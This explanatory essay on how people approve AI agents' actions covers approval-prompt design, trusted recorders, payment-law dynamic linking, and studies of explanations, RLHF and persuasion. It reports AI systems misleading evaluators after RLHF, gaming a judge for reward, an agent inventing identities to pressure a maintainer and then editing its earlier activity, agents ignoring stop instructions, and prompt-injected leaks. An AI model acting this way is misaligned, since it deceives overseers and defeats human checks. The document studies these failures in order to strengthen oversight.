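Screening readers also find out more about their mistakes than approvers do. Further tests show whether a recalled woman had cancer, and programmes trace cancers that appear between screenings. Few approvers get similar information, so it is harder to give them feedback on their individual performance. In the monitoring experiments, that kind of feedback restored the advantage of pairs.

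The rules for resolving disagreements matter as much in approving agent actions as in reading mammograms. A two-person rule, such as the EU's for some biometric identifications, adds little if the second person just confirms the first person's verdict. Anna, the hypothetical approver, refuses 80% of dangerous requests and 10% of legitimate ones. The table shows the effect of adding a second approver with the same rates, assuming that one refusal is enough to stop an action.

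| Arrangement | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anna alone | 80% | 10% |
| Anna and a colleague who copies her answer | 80% | 10% |
| Anna and a blind colleague whose errors are unrelated to hers | 96% | 19% |

A colleague who copies Anna's verdict doubles the labour without changing any decisions. A colleague who has not seen her verdict catches four fifths of the dangerous requests she misses, but the pair refuses nearly twice as many legitimate actions as Anna would alone. A third person could settle disagreements, as in England, and allow many of those legitimate actions. But the arbiter would also see some dangerous requests that only one approver had refused, and could wrongly allow them.

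## What should the approver be shown?

A second approver adds little if both people read the same incomplete prompt. In the invoice case, the prompt didn't show that report.csv contained raw invoice rows, so additional approvers could not have learned this from it, however carefully they read. The problems an approver can catch depend on what the prompt shows and where that information comes from.

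### The agent's account and the record

Some of the information on an approval screen comes from the agent itself, such as a statement that it has prepared the summary and will now send it to the auditor. Other information comes from ordinary software that logs each command the agent issues and the command's exact inputs and effects. Hossain and colleagues call this software a trusted recorder. An approver can rely on it because neither the agent nor an attacker who steers the agent can change what it writes, so a log in a folder that the agent may edit wouldn't qualify.

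One way to tell an account from a record is to ask whether the agent could have changed the words without changing what it did. For example, it could call the raw rows a summary and still send the raw rows, but it could change the recipient in the mail server's log only by sending the email to someone else.

Screens often mix the two. Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser, shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who had it order a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The text log listed three items in the cart, and the user believed it, but the browser showed only two.

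A record is also limited to the tools that the recorder monitors, and it shows what the agent did but not whether the user wanted it. It can be as hard to read as the chain of shell commands in the Codex case.

### What a payment approval has to display

European law already regulates one kind of approval prompt in detail. When people pay online, their bank often has to confirm their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a rule called dynamic linking. It appears in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* and includes these requirements:

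- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee to which the payer agreed.

Suppose a customer approves a payment of €480 to a plumber, and malicious software then replaces the plumber's account number with another. The code no longer matches the payment, so the bank must reject the code. A questioner told the European Banking Authority (EBA) that some hardware tokens accept only digits and can't calculate a code from a full account number that contains letters. The EBA answered that the regulation leaves the technical method open and that banks don't have to compute the code on the payer's own device.

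Batches are harder to approve safely than single actions. For several payments at once, the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees, and EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* records a question about whether the payer must be made aware of every payee. The same question arises when an agent requests permission to send 40 emails, since a prompt that gives only the number would hide a wrong recipient. Even a complete list of payees doesn't show how the total is divided. If a customer approves €500 each for two suppliers, a code tied only to the total and the payees would still match payments of €900 and €100.

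The rule may change, because the EU is reforming its payment law. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that in April member states' ambassadors approved a package that also covers strong authentication.

Hossain and colleagues' approval system applies a similar rule to agents. Approval of a file could include a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. Approval of a command such as "python3 setup.py" would have to cover the script as well.

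Dynamic linking prevents substitution, but it doesn't protect a customer who has been deceived by a fraudster. The customer sees the correct amount and the fraudster's account, and approves both. The amount and payee also describe a payment almost completely, whereas the recipient and file name describe very little of what an email discloses.

### When every step looks harmless

The invoice email would pass a check modelled on the payment rule, because the software sends the exact file shown on the screen to the exact address shown. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which are evident from the requested action alone, from cumulative violations, which become evident only when someone relates the action to earlier steps.

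| Step | Would it look acceptable on its own? |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the invoices and the supplier's note | Yes, the task requires it |
| The agent copies the raw rows into report.csv | Yes, the file is still inside the company |
| The agent emails report.csv to the auditor | Yes, the user approved email and this recipient |
| Result: the auditor receives the raw rows | No, the user allowed "summary totals only" |

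To recognize the violation, the approver needs the user's restriction, the exact action, and the history that connects them. Hossain and colleagues' software reconstructs this history by tracking where each file's contents came from. Whenever the agent writes a new file, the software applies the rule

sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ … ∪ sources(input k)

which means that the new file inherits every source of every file that went into it. Renaming or copying a file therefore doesn't hide its origin.

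The rule is deliberately cautious, since a file inherits a source even if the agent used none of the source's text. Even a proper summary of the totals would have the raw rows in its history, so the software can't block every such file. It has to compare how the agent made the file with what the user allowed.

It returns one of three results: allowed, violation or unknown. Unknown means the record is incomplete. This result is useful because an approver could easily mistake missing evidence for evidence that nothing is wrong.

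### What people miss in a long trace

A prompt could show the approver everything instead of only the relevant history. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tested how well people find errors this way in three studies of Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, who worked at a large technology company and had experience with AI agents.

In the initial study, participants ran several tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. They still ended up with a wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of aquarium passes with daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

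Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. Some noticed a problem but did nothing about it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The researchers then tried shorter summaries. The next 12 participants used one of three designs for each question to judge whether the agent had answered it correctly.

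| Design | What it emphasizes | Wrong answers recognized | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The sequence of steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But an agent can follow a reasonable plan, visit the right website and then read the wrong price. This is the reverse of the fruit-fly case, in which an unsound method happened to give an acceptable figure. Participants recognized errors at the lowest rate with the flowchart, which makes the plan most prominent.

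Some participants also accepted a wrong answer because the screen offered evidence for it, even though they hadn't opened all the screenshots. The ranking of the designs is uncertain because each design was tested with its own three questions, and some questions may have been harder.

### Faster checking with misplaced confidence

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

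| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface but didn't find more of them. Accuracy was slightly higher only because people using the original trace rejected two correct answers. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study was small, so the true difference in confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.88 standard deviations, and the gain in speed is also uncertain.

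The green ticks may explain some of this confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the trace still got a green tick. This made the agent's account look like an independent inspection.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. They spent nearly four minutes on each answer. Approvers who spend 10 or 15 seconds on a prompt don't have time to read a trace this way, so the prompt has to show them the decisive fact.

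### Four versions of one approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested how much of the history to display and how to arrange it. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval prompt, 20 to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about unsafe ones.

The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action, and the detailed prompt added the tool's exact inputs. The chronological log also included the user's original instruction and every recorded event. The final version, which the researchers call a Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but quoted the user's restriction at the top, highlighted the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". It didn't label the request as a violation.

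| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d' | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds |

People refused more requests of both kinds as the prompts became fuller, so greater wariness explains part of the drop in unsafe approvals. It doesn't explain the rise in d', which measures how well people tell the two kinds apart and is calculated here from the pooled rates. Suppose the volunteers with the ledger had been no more discerning than those with the conventional prompt, but had refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, as they actually did. Then

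z(catch rate) = d' + z(false refusal rate) = 1.257 − 1.073 = 0.184

which corresponds to a catch rate of 57%. Their actual catch rate was 76%, compared with 45% for the conventional prompt. Wariness alone would thus account for about 12 of the 31 percentage points gained.

The sample is small for such comparisons. Even if every decision counts as a separate trial, the rise of about 0.5 in d' has a standard error of roughly 0.28, so chance could explain a good part of it. The benefit of organizing the facts is even less certain. After statistical adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Nearly three quarters of the total drop came with the log, which suggests that having the evidence matters more than how it is arranged.

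Fuller prompts also take longer to review. At the median speeds, 100 requests a day would take 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and 55 minutes with the ledger. The volunteers found the log and the ledger clearly more demanding than the conventional prompt. The ledger was no better than the log for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. With either version, people approved 7 of 30 such requests, perhaps because one sentence can't convey how a file passed through several others.

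These catch rates don't carry over to daily work, because half of the requests were unsafe and the volunteers knew their task was to review them. The differences between the versions might also shrink in daily work, because a better prompt doesn't help someone who has stopped reading prompts. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

### Errors in the summary itself

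The experiment assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In a separate test without human participants, the software behind the ledger detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised 5 false alarms on 120 legitimate actions.

These misses would reduce the ledger's benefit. If approvers caught 76% of violations that the software detected, and did no better than with the conventional prompt on the other 13, the overall catch rate would be

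(107/120 × 75.8%) + (13/120 × 45.0%) ≈ 72%

The true figure could be lower, because a tidy summary with nothing alarming in it may reassure people more than a bare prompt would. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether approvers notice summaries that are deliberately wrong or incomplete.

The software needs a nearly complete record of what the agent did. It detected 86% of cumulative violations with the full record, but only 64% when part of it was missing. Without the links between files and their sources, it detected 60%. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's instruction, detection fell to 38% and false alarms rose from 4% to 12.5% of legitimate actions. Generic warnings about sensitive data appear to work less well than checking against the restriction the user stated.

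### When an explanation makes checking easier

An agent can also explain the action it proposes. In theory, a bad explanation should alert the approver to a bad decision. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 participants, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying its answers would not be the best strategy.

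On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words, were right 88% of the time. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to see.

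Explanations written by a human didn't raise overall accuracy significantly either, so poor explanations weren't the whole problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the explanations in such experiments saved people too little work. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will skip the check and accept the AI's answer.

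Across five experiments, 731 participants had to find the way out of mazes. An AI suggested one of four exits and was wrong for about one maze in five. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Seeing the route made people accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which are laborious to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, because they took so much effort to follow.

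Making the mistake obvious had the strongest effect. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people tried this version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

A simple inequality captures the argument. For an approver, a check is worth making if

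p × q × L > k

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, q the chance that the check reveals the problem, L the approver's own loss from approving a wrong action, and k the cost of the check. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, and a 30-second check reveals half of the errors. The check pays only if a mistake would cost the approver more than 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours. If a better prompt cuts the check to three seconds, the threshold falls to less than two hours. An explanation helps, in other words, if it makes checking cheaper than trusting, once the expected cost of a mistake counts as part of the price of trust.

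The loss in this formula is the approver's own, which may be far smaller than the company's. An employee who would face no consequences for a leaked file has little reason to spend even three seconds on the prompt, however clear it is.

The maze results may also overstate how much explanations help, because the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault, a crossed wall. If an agent mistakes raw rows for a summary, its explanation will have no such fault.

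### Evidence or a verdict

An AI system can help a checker by finding relevant evidence, giving its own verdict, or doing both. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Other researchers at the company then compared these kinds of help.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. Different groups, of about 72 people on average, saw different parts of its output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time.

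People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people with the evidence scored 64.0% and people without help scored 61.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help, so they gained nothing overall. The researchers also tried a debate, in which the AI argued for and against each sentence, but this neither misled people nor helped them.

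A quotation can be useful even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Likewise, an approver who reads that report.csv contains 412 separate invoices can see that it isn't a summary, whatever the agent has concluded. But whoever selects the evidence can bias it. In this study the AI chose the quotations, and it could mislead people by omitting awkward facts, even without stating a verdict. For approvals, it is safer to take the evidence from a recorder that the agent can't influence.

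The ledger follows the same principle. It shows an action's effect, and the approver compares that effect with the restriction. Hossain and colleagues didn't test a version that added a verdict, so their experiment doesn't show whether leaving the verdict out helped. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that it might have helped, at least where the software is often wrong.

Evidence may also help less as people gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with a more practised group, accuracy without help on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than no help. A display that helps new employees could therefore mislead them once they know the work, and a company that tested it only on beginners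 would miss this change.

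## Can an AI system persuade the person checking it?

Even with a reliable record on the screen, an approver usually also reads what the agent has written about its action, such as a summary or a reason. Those words can win approval for a bad action in three different ways:

- A fluent system writes clearly and confidently about everything, including its mistakes, without aiming at the approver's consent.
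- A system whose training rewarded human approval has learned to write what people rated highly, which can include convincing wrong answers.
- A system that seeks approval treats the person's refusal as an obstacle to its task. In a scenario from *LLM Wardens* (2026), for example, an AI assistant tries to trick a user into granting access to the whole home directory when it needs only the project folder.

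Fluency alone measurably affects whether people accept an AI's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers they could not verify. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The same effect on an approver would lower both the catch rate and the false refusal rate. Many approvers can verify at least something, though, so the effect may be weaker when the evidence is easy to reach.

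### How human ratings can reward looking right

Developers commonly train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

1. People rate a sample of the model's outputs.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking people about every output would cost too much.
3. The first model produces many more outputs, and the reward model scores them.
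4. Training adjusts the first model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

If hurried raters tend to approve confident answers with a subtle flaw, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training makes the AI model produce them more often. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the AI model having any notion of deceiving people.

A simple formula shows why the ratings can't reveal the problem:

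approval rate = q × a + (1 − q) × w

Suppose a model gets 50% of its answers right, and raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 60% overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and raters approve 65% of them, the overall approval rate rises to 72.5%. To reach the same rate by improving accuracy alone, the model would have to get about 81% of its answers right. When a task is hard, it may be much easier to make wrong answers convincing than to make that many more answers right.

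### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and access to the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

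The table converts the results into catch rates, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators didn't accept. The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one built for that task and one based on general preferences about chatbot answers.

| Task | Rise in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
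| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. Evaluators spent at least as much time on outputs from the trained models, so laziness doesn't explain the lower catch rates. The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the students wrote.

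Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognizing flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models in Wen and colleagues' own study. A tool that detects planned sabotage may therefore miss misleading answers that arise by accident.

### A dispute about the training

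Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, which meant the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the passages at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check whether it was true.

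Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the questions with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, gave both models the full passage and fixed some smaller problems. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. In another run, they kept the newer language model but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the decline seen in the original run didn't return, so the choice of model and other details also matter.

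Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they argue that many companies also cut long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. That is a reasonable way to model such raters, but the original paper presented its setup as ordinary practice and didn't mention cutting the inputs or withholding the passage.

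The objection is mostly about why the evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the training. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the study with evaluators or retrain the programming model. But the experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default. It shows what can happen when the source of the reward can't see the evidence. An approver can't see it either when the approval prompt omits a file's contents.

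Evidence from a newer model suggests that a checker can be misled even with complete information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. Its reward was the approval of a weaker AI judge, which saw the whole question and solution. As training continued, the judge approved more solutions while the model's accuracy fell. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues didn't test whether the solutions would also fool people.

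Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that developers optimized on users' feedback. Clicks on approval prompts would be a particularly poor training signal. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, training on those clicks would have rewarded the agent for more than six in seven of the dangerous ones.

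### AI against champion debaters

None of these models had instructions to persuade anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied models that were told to persuade people. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

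| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the unpolitical chat |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

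The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

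In a separate experiment, the AI also led people to give more money to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

### From opinions to approvals

These results apply only partly to an approver. Views on public policy depend on values as well as facts, so nobody can settle them by checking a file for ten seconds. Participants also had no reliable record prepared for them, so they could resolve doubts about a policy only through the conversation. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, far longer than most people spend on an approval prompt. The AI also had instructions to persuade, whereas an ordinary agent has instructions to complete a task, such as reconciling invoices.

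Other differences make the findings more worrying for approvals. The effect on attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but an agent needs to persuade its approver only once, because it will have sent the email before the approver has second thoughts. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so the average shift included many people who switched sides. Prior knowledge isn't much protection either, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

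The finding about volume probably applies best to agent approvals, because it doesn't depend on politics. A long justification for sending report.csv contains more statements than an approver will check, and each one can make the request seem more justified. A company could easily limit the agent's explanation to a few lines, though nobody has tested whether this would help approvers catch more bad requests. It would also need to keep the record complete, since cutting evidence along with argument would leave the approver worse off.

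### A software maintainer under pressure

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that worked to obtain a real person's approval. In July 2026 AISI ran AI agents through a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

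In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source project, where a maintainer decides which changes to accept. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

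AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone or to avoid contacting people. It thinks the deception arose because the agent kept looking for a way to complete a hard task. In some runs a configuration error led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, but similar behaviour also occurred when the instructions were adequate. AISI reports no clear sign of such behaviour in ordinary use. It can't yet tell when the agent treated the situation as real and when it treated it as a fictional test.

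A maintainer has good reason to accept a change that several people separately endorse. The invented identities gave the appearance of such support, but multiple accounts run by one agent add no information. An approver who counts endorsements, from people or from other AI agents, therefore needs to know where they come from.

The refusal shows that a person can withstand this kind of pressure, but one case is very weak evidence of how often people do. Even if maintainers caught only 13.6% of such attempts, the rate in Anthropic's test, a single attempt would have about a one-in-seven chance of being refused. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

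Maintainers also have advantages over most approvers. They can read the proposed change itself, expect some proposals from strangers to be bad, and lose little by saying no. Someone approving their own agent's actions has often seen the agent succeed hundreds of times and is waiting for the result.

Persistence would make the approver's task harder still. The agent considered adopting a fresh identity to continue after the challenge. If an approver refuses a bad request 90% of the time and each attempt looks new, the chance of refusing five in a row is only

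0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the next approver could see earlier refusals, repeated attempts would be less likely to succeed.

### A second AI that argues back

One way to counter a persuasive system is to have another system argue against it. In AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, so a judge who couldn't find the flaw alone can recognize it once the opponent points it out. In a simpler version, a critic looks for faults in a single proposal.

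Early experiments with human judges gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't make people more accurate on questions about long passages, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. Part of that benefit probably came from the quotations, which gave the judges evidence they would otherwise have lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Jain and colleagues' debates about factual claims, described earlier, neither helped people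 nor misled them.

Carro and colleagues ran five new experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

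The result favours debate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve. When participants answered a related question instead of the one debated, their gain was smaller and could be due to chance.

The figure for the single adviser also doesn't mean that people resisted persuasion. The adviser had to argue for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. If it persuaded people equally well in both cases, the gains and losses in average accuracy would cancel out. An agent that asks for approval resembles this adviser, since it always argues for its own action.

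Weighting votes by participants' confidence worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in groups where most members shared a view, lone dissenting judges gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, debate did not consistently help and sometimes reduced accuracy.

### When the critic doesn't help

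Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic is useful. They tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. In three pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often when a critic was added, and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two, the critic had no effect. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objection instead of merely noting it. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and human judges might behave differently, but both conditions seem just as necessary when the judge is a person.

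A critic can also persuade the checker. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to argue against solutions to mathematics problems, which kept the judge reliable for much longer. Without a word limit, however, the critic's objections grew long and won almost every case, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers capped the objections at 150 words or fewer, which removed some useful detail. People also respond to the number of claims, so a human approver may need a similar limit on both sides of the argument.

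Shared errors can cancel the benefit entirely. Suppose an approver working alone catches 45% of bad actions. With a critic, the approver catches 85% of the bad actions the critic objects to, but only 20% of those it doesn't, because the critic's silence is reassuring.

| Critic | Bad actions it objects to | Bad actions the approver catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 of 100 |
| Often makes the same mistakes as the agent | 38 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
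| Rarely makes the same mistakes | 80 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

With these invented numbers, a critic that finds more than a third of the bad actions leaves the approver no better off, because the harm from its failure to object to the others cancels out the benefit of its objections.

Forcing the critic to object every time, as in a formal debate, removes the false reassurance. But nearly all of an agent's actions are legitimate, so the approver would have to read hundreds of objections to harmless requests and would probably learn to ignore them. And if neither system has the decisive fact, the objection won't address the real problem.

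In the invoice case, a critic that reads only the agent's summary would probably find nothing wrong with the email, whichever company made the critic. A copy of the agent's own model, if given the user's original instruction and the contents of report.csv, could flag that the file contains individual invoices although the user allowed only totals. The approver can confirm that objection by opening the file. The critic should not take instructions from the supplier's note, because the planted text that steered the agent could also steer the critic.

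## Who should check, and at what point in the agent's work?

In the invoice case, the user had several chances to stop the leak. Before the agent started, they could have set a rule against sending invoice data outside the company, or read the agent's plan. When the approval prompt appeared, they could have opened the attachment. Once the email was sent, they could have found the mistake but not reversed it. As the work goes on, a person can learn more about what the agent is doing but can undo less of it.

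| Decision point | What the person can know | What they can still prevent or undo | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written in advance | Kinds of action, but not the particular case | Everything | Writing and updating the rules; a broad rule may block useful work |
| Approval of a plan | The intended route, but not the exact commands | Everything | One longer decision per task |
| Approval of each action | The exact action, and its history if the prompt shows it | This action, but perhaps not earlier ones | An interruption for every action |
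| Automated reviewer that passes some cases to a person | The exact action in those cases, and nothing about the rest | The actions passed on; the others only if they are reversible | Computing time and a few interruptions |
| Inspection of the result | What the agent produced | Only reversible effects | Long reading, plus repairs |

Many products combine several of these. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval of individual actions, and 14 accept written rules. None relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. The researchers take this as evidence that human participation is more reliable than full automation, but developers may also choose what is easiest to build. Practice has also changed since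 April. Interactive sessions of Claude Code now start in auto mode on every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Rules need something to enforce them

A written rule protects the user only if the agent can't ignore it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Many products keep users' rules in a text file that the agent interprets. Wang and colleagues compare this to "asking the agent to promise to behave", because planted text that misleads the agent can also make it disregard the rules. A limit such as "read only files in this folder" is safer, since ordinary software can check every file path against it.

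Who can change the rules also matters. A programmer who downloads a stranger's project also gets its settings file, so Claude Code doesn't let that file turn on auto mode or turn off permission checks, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

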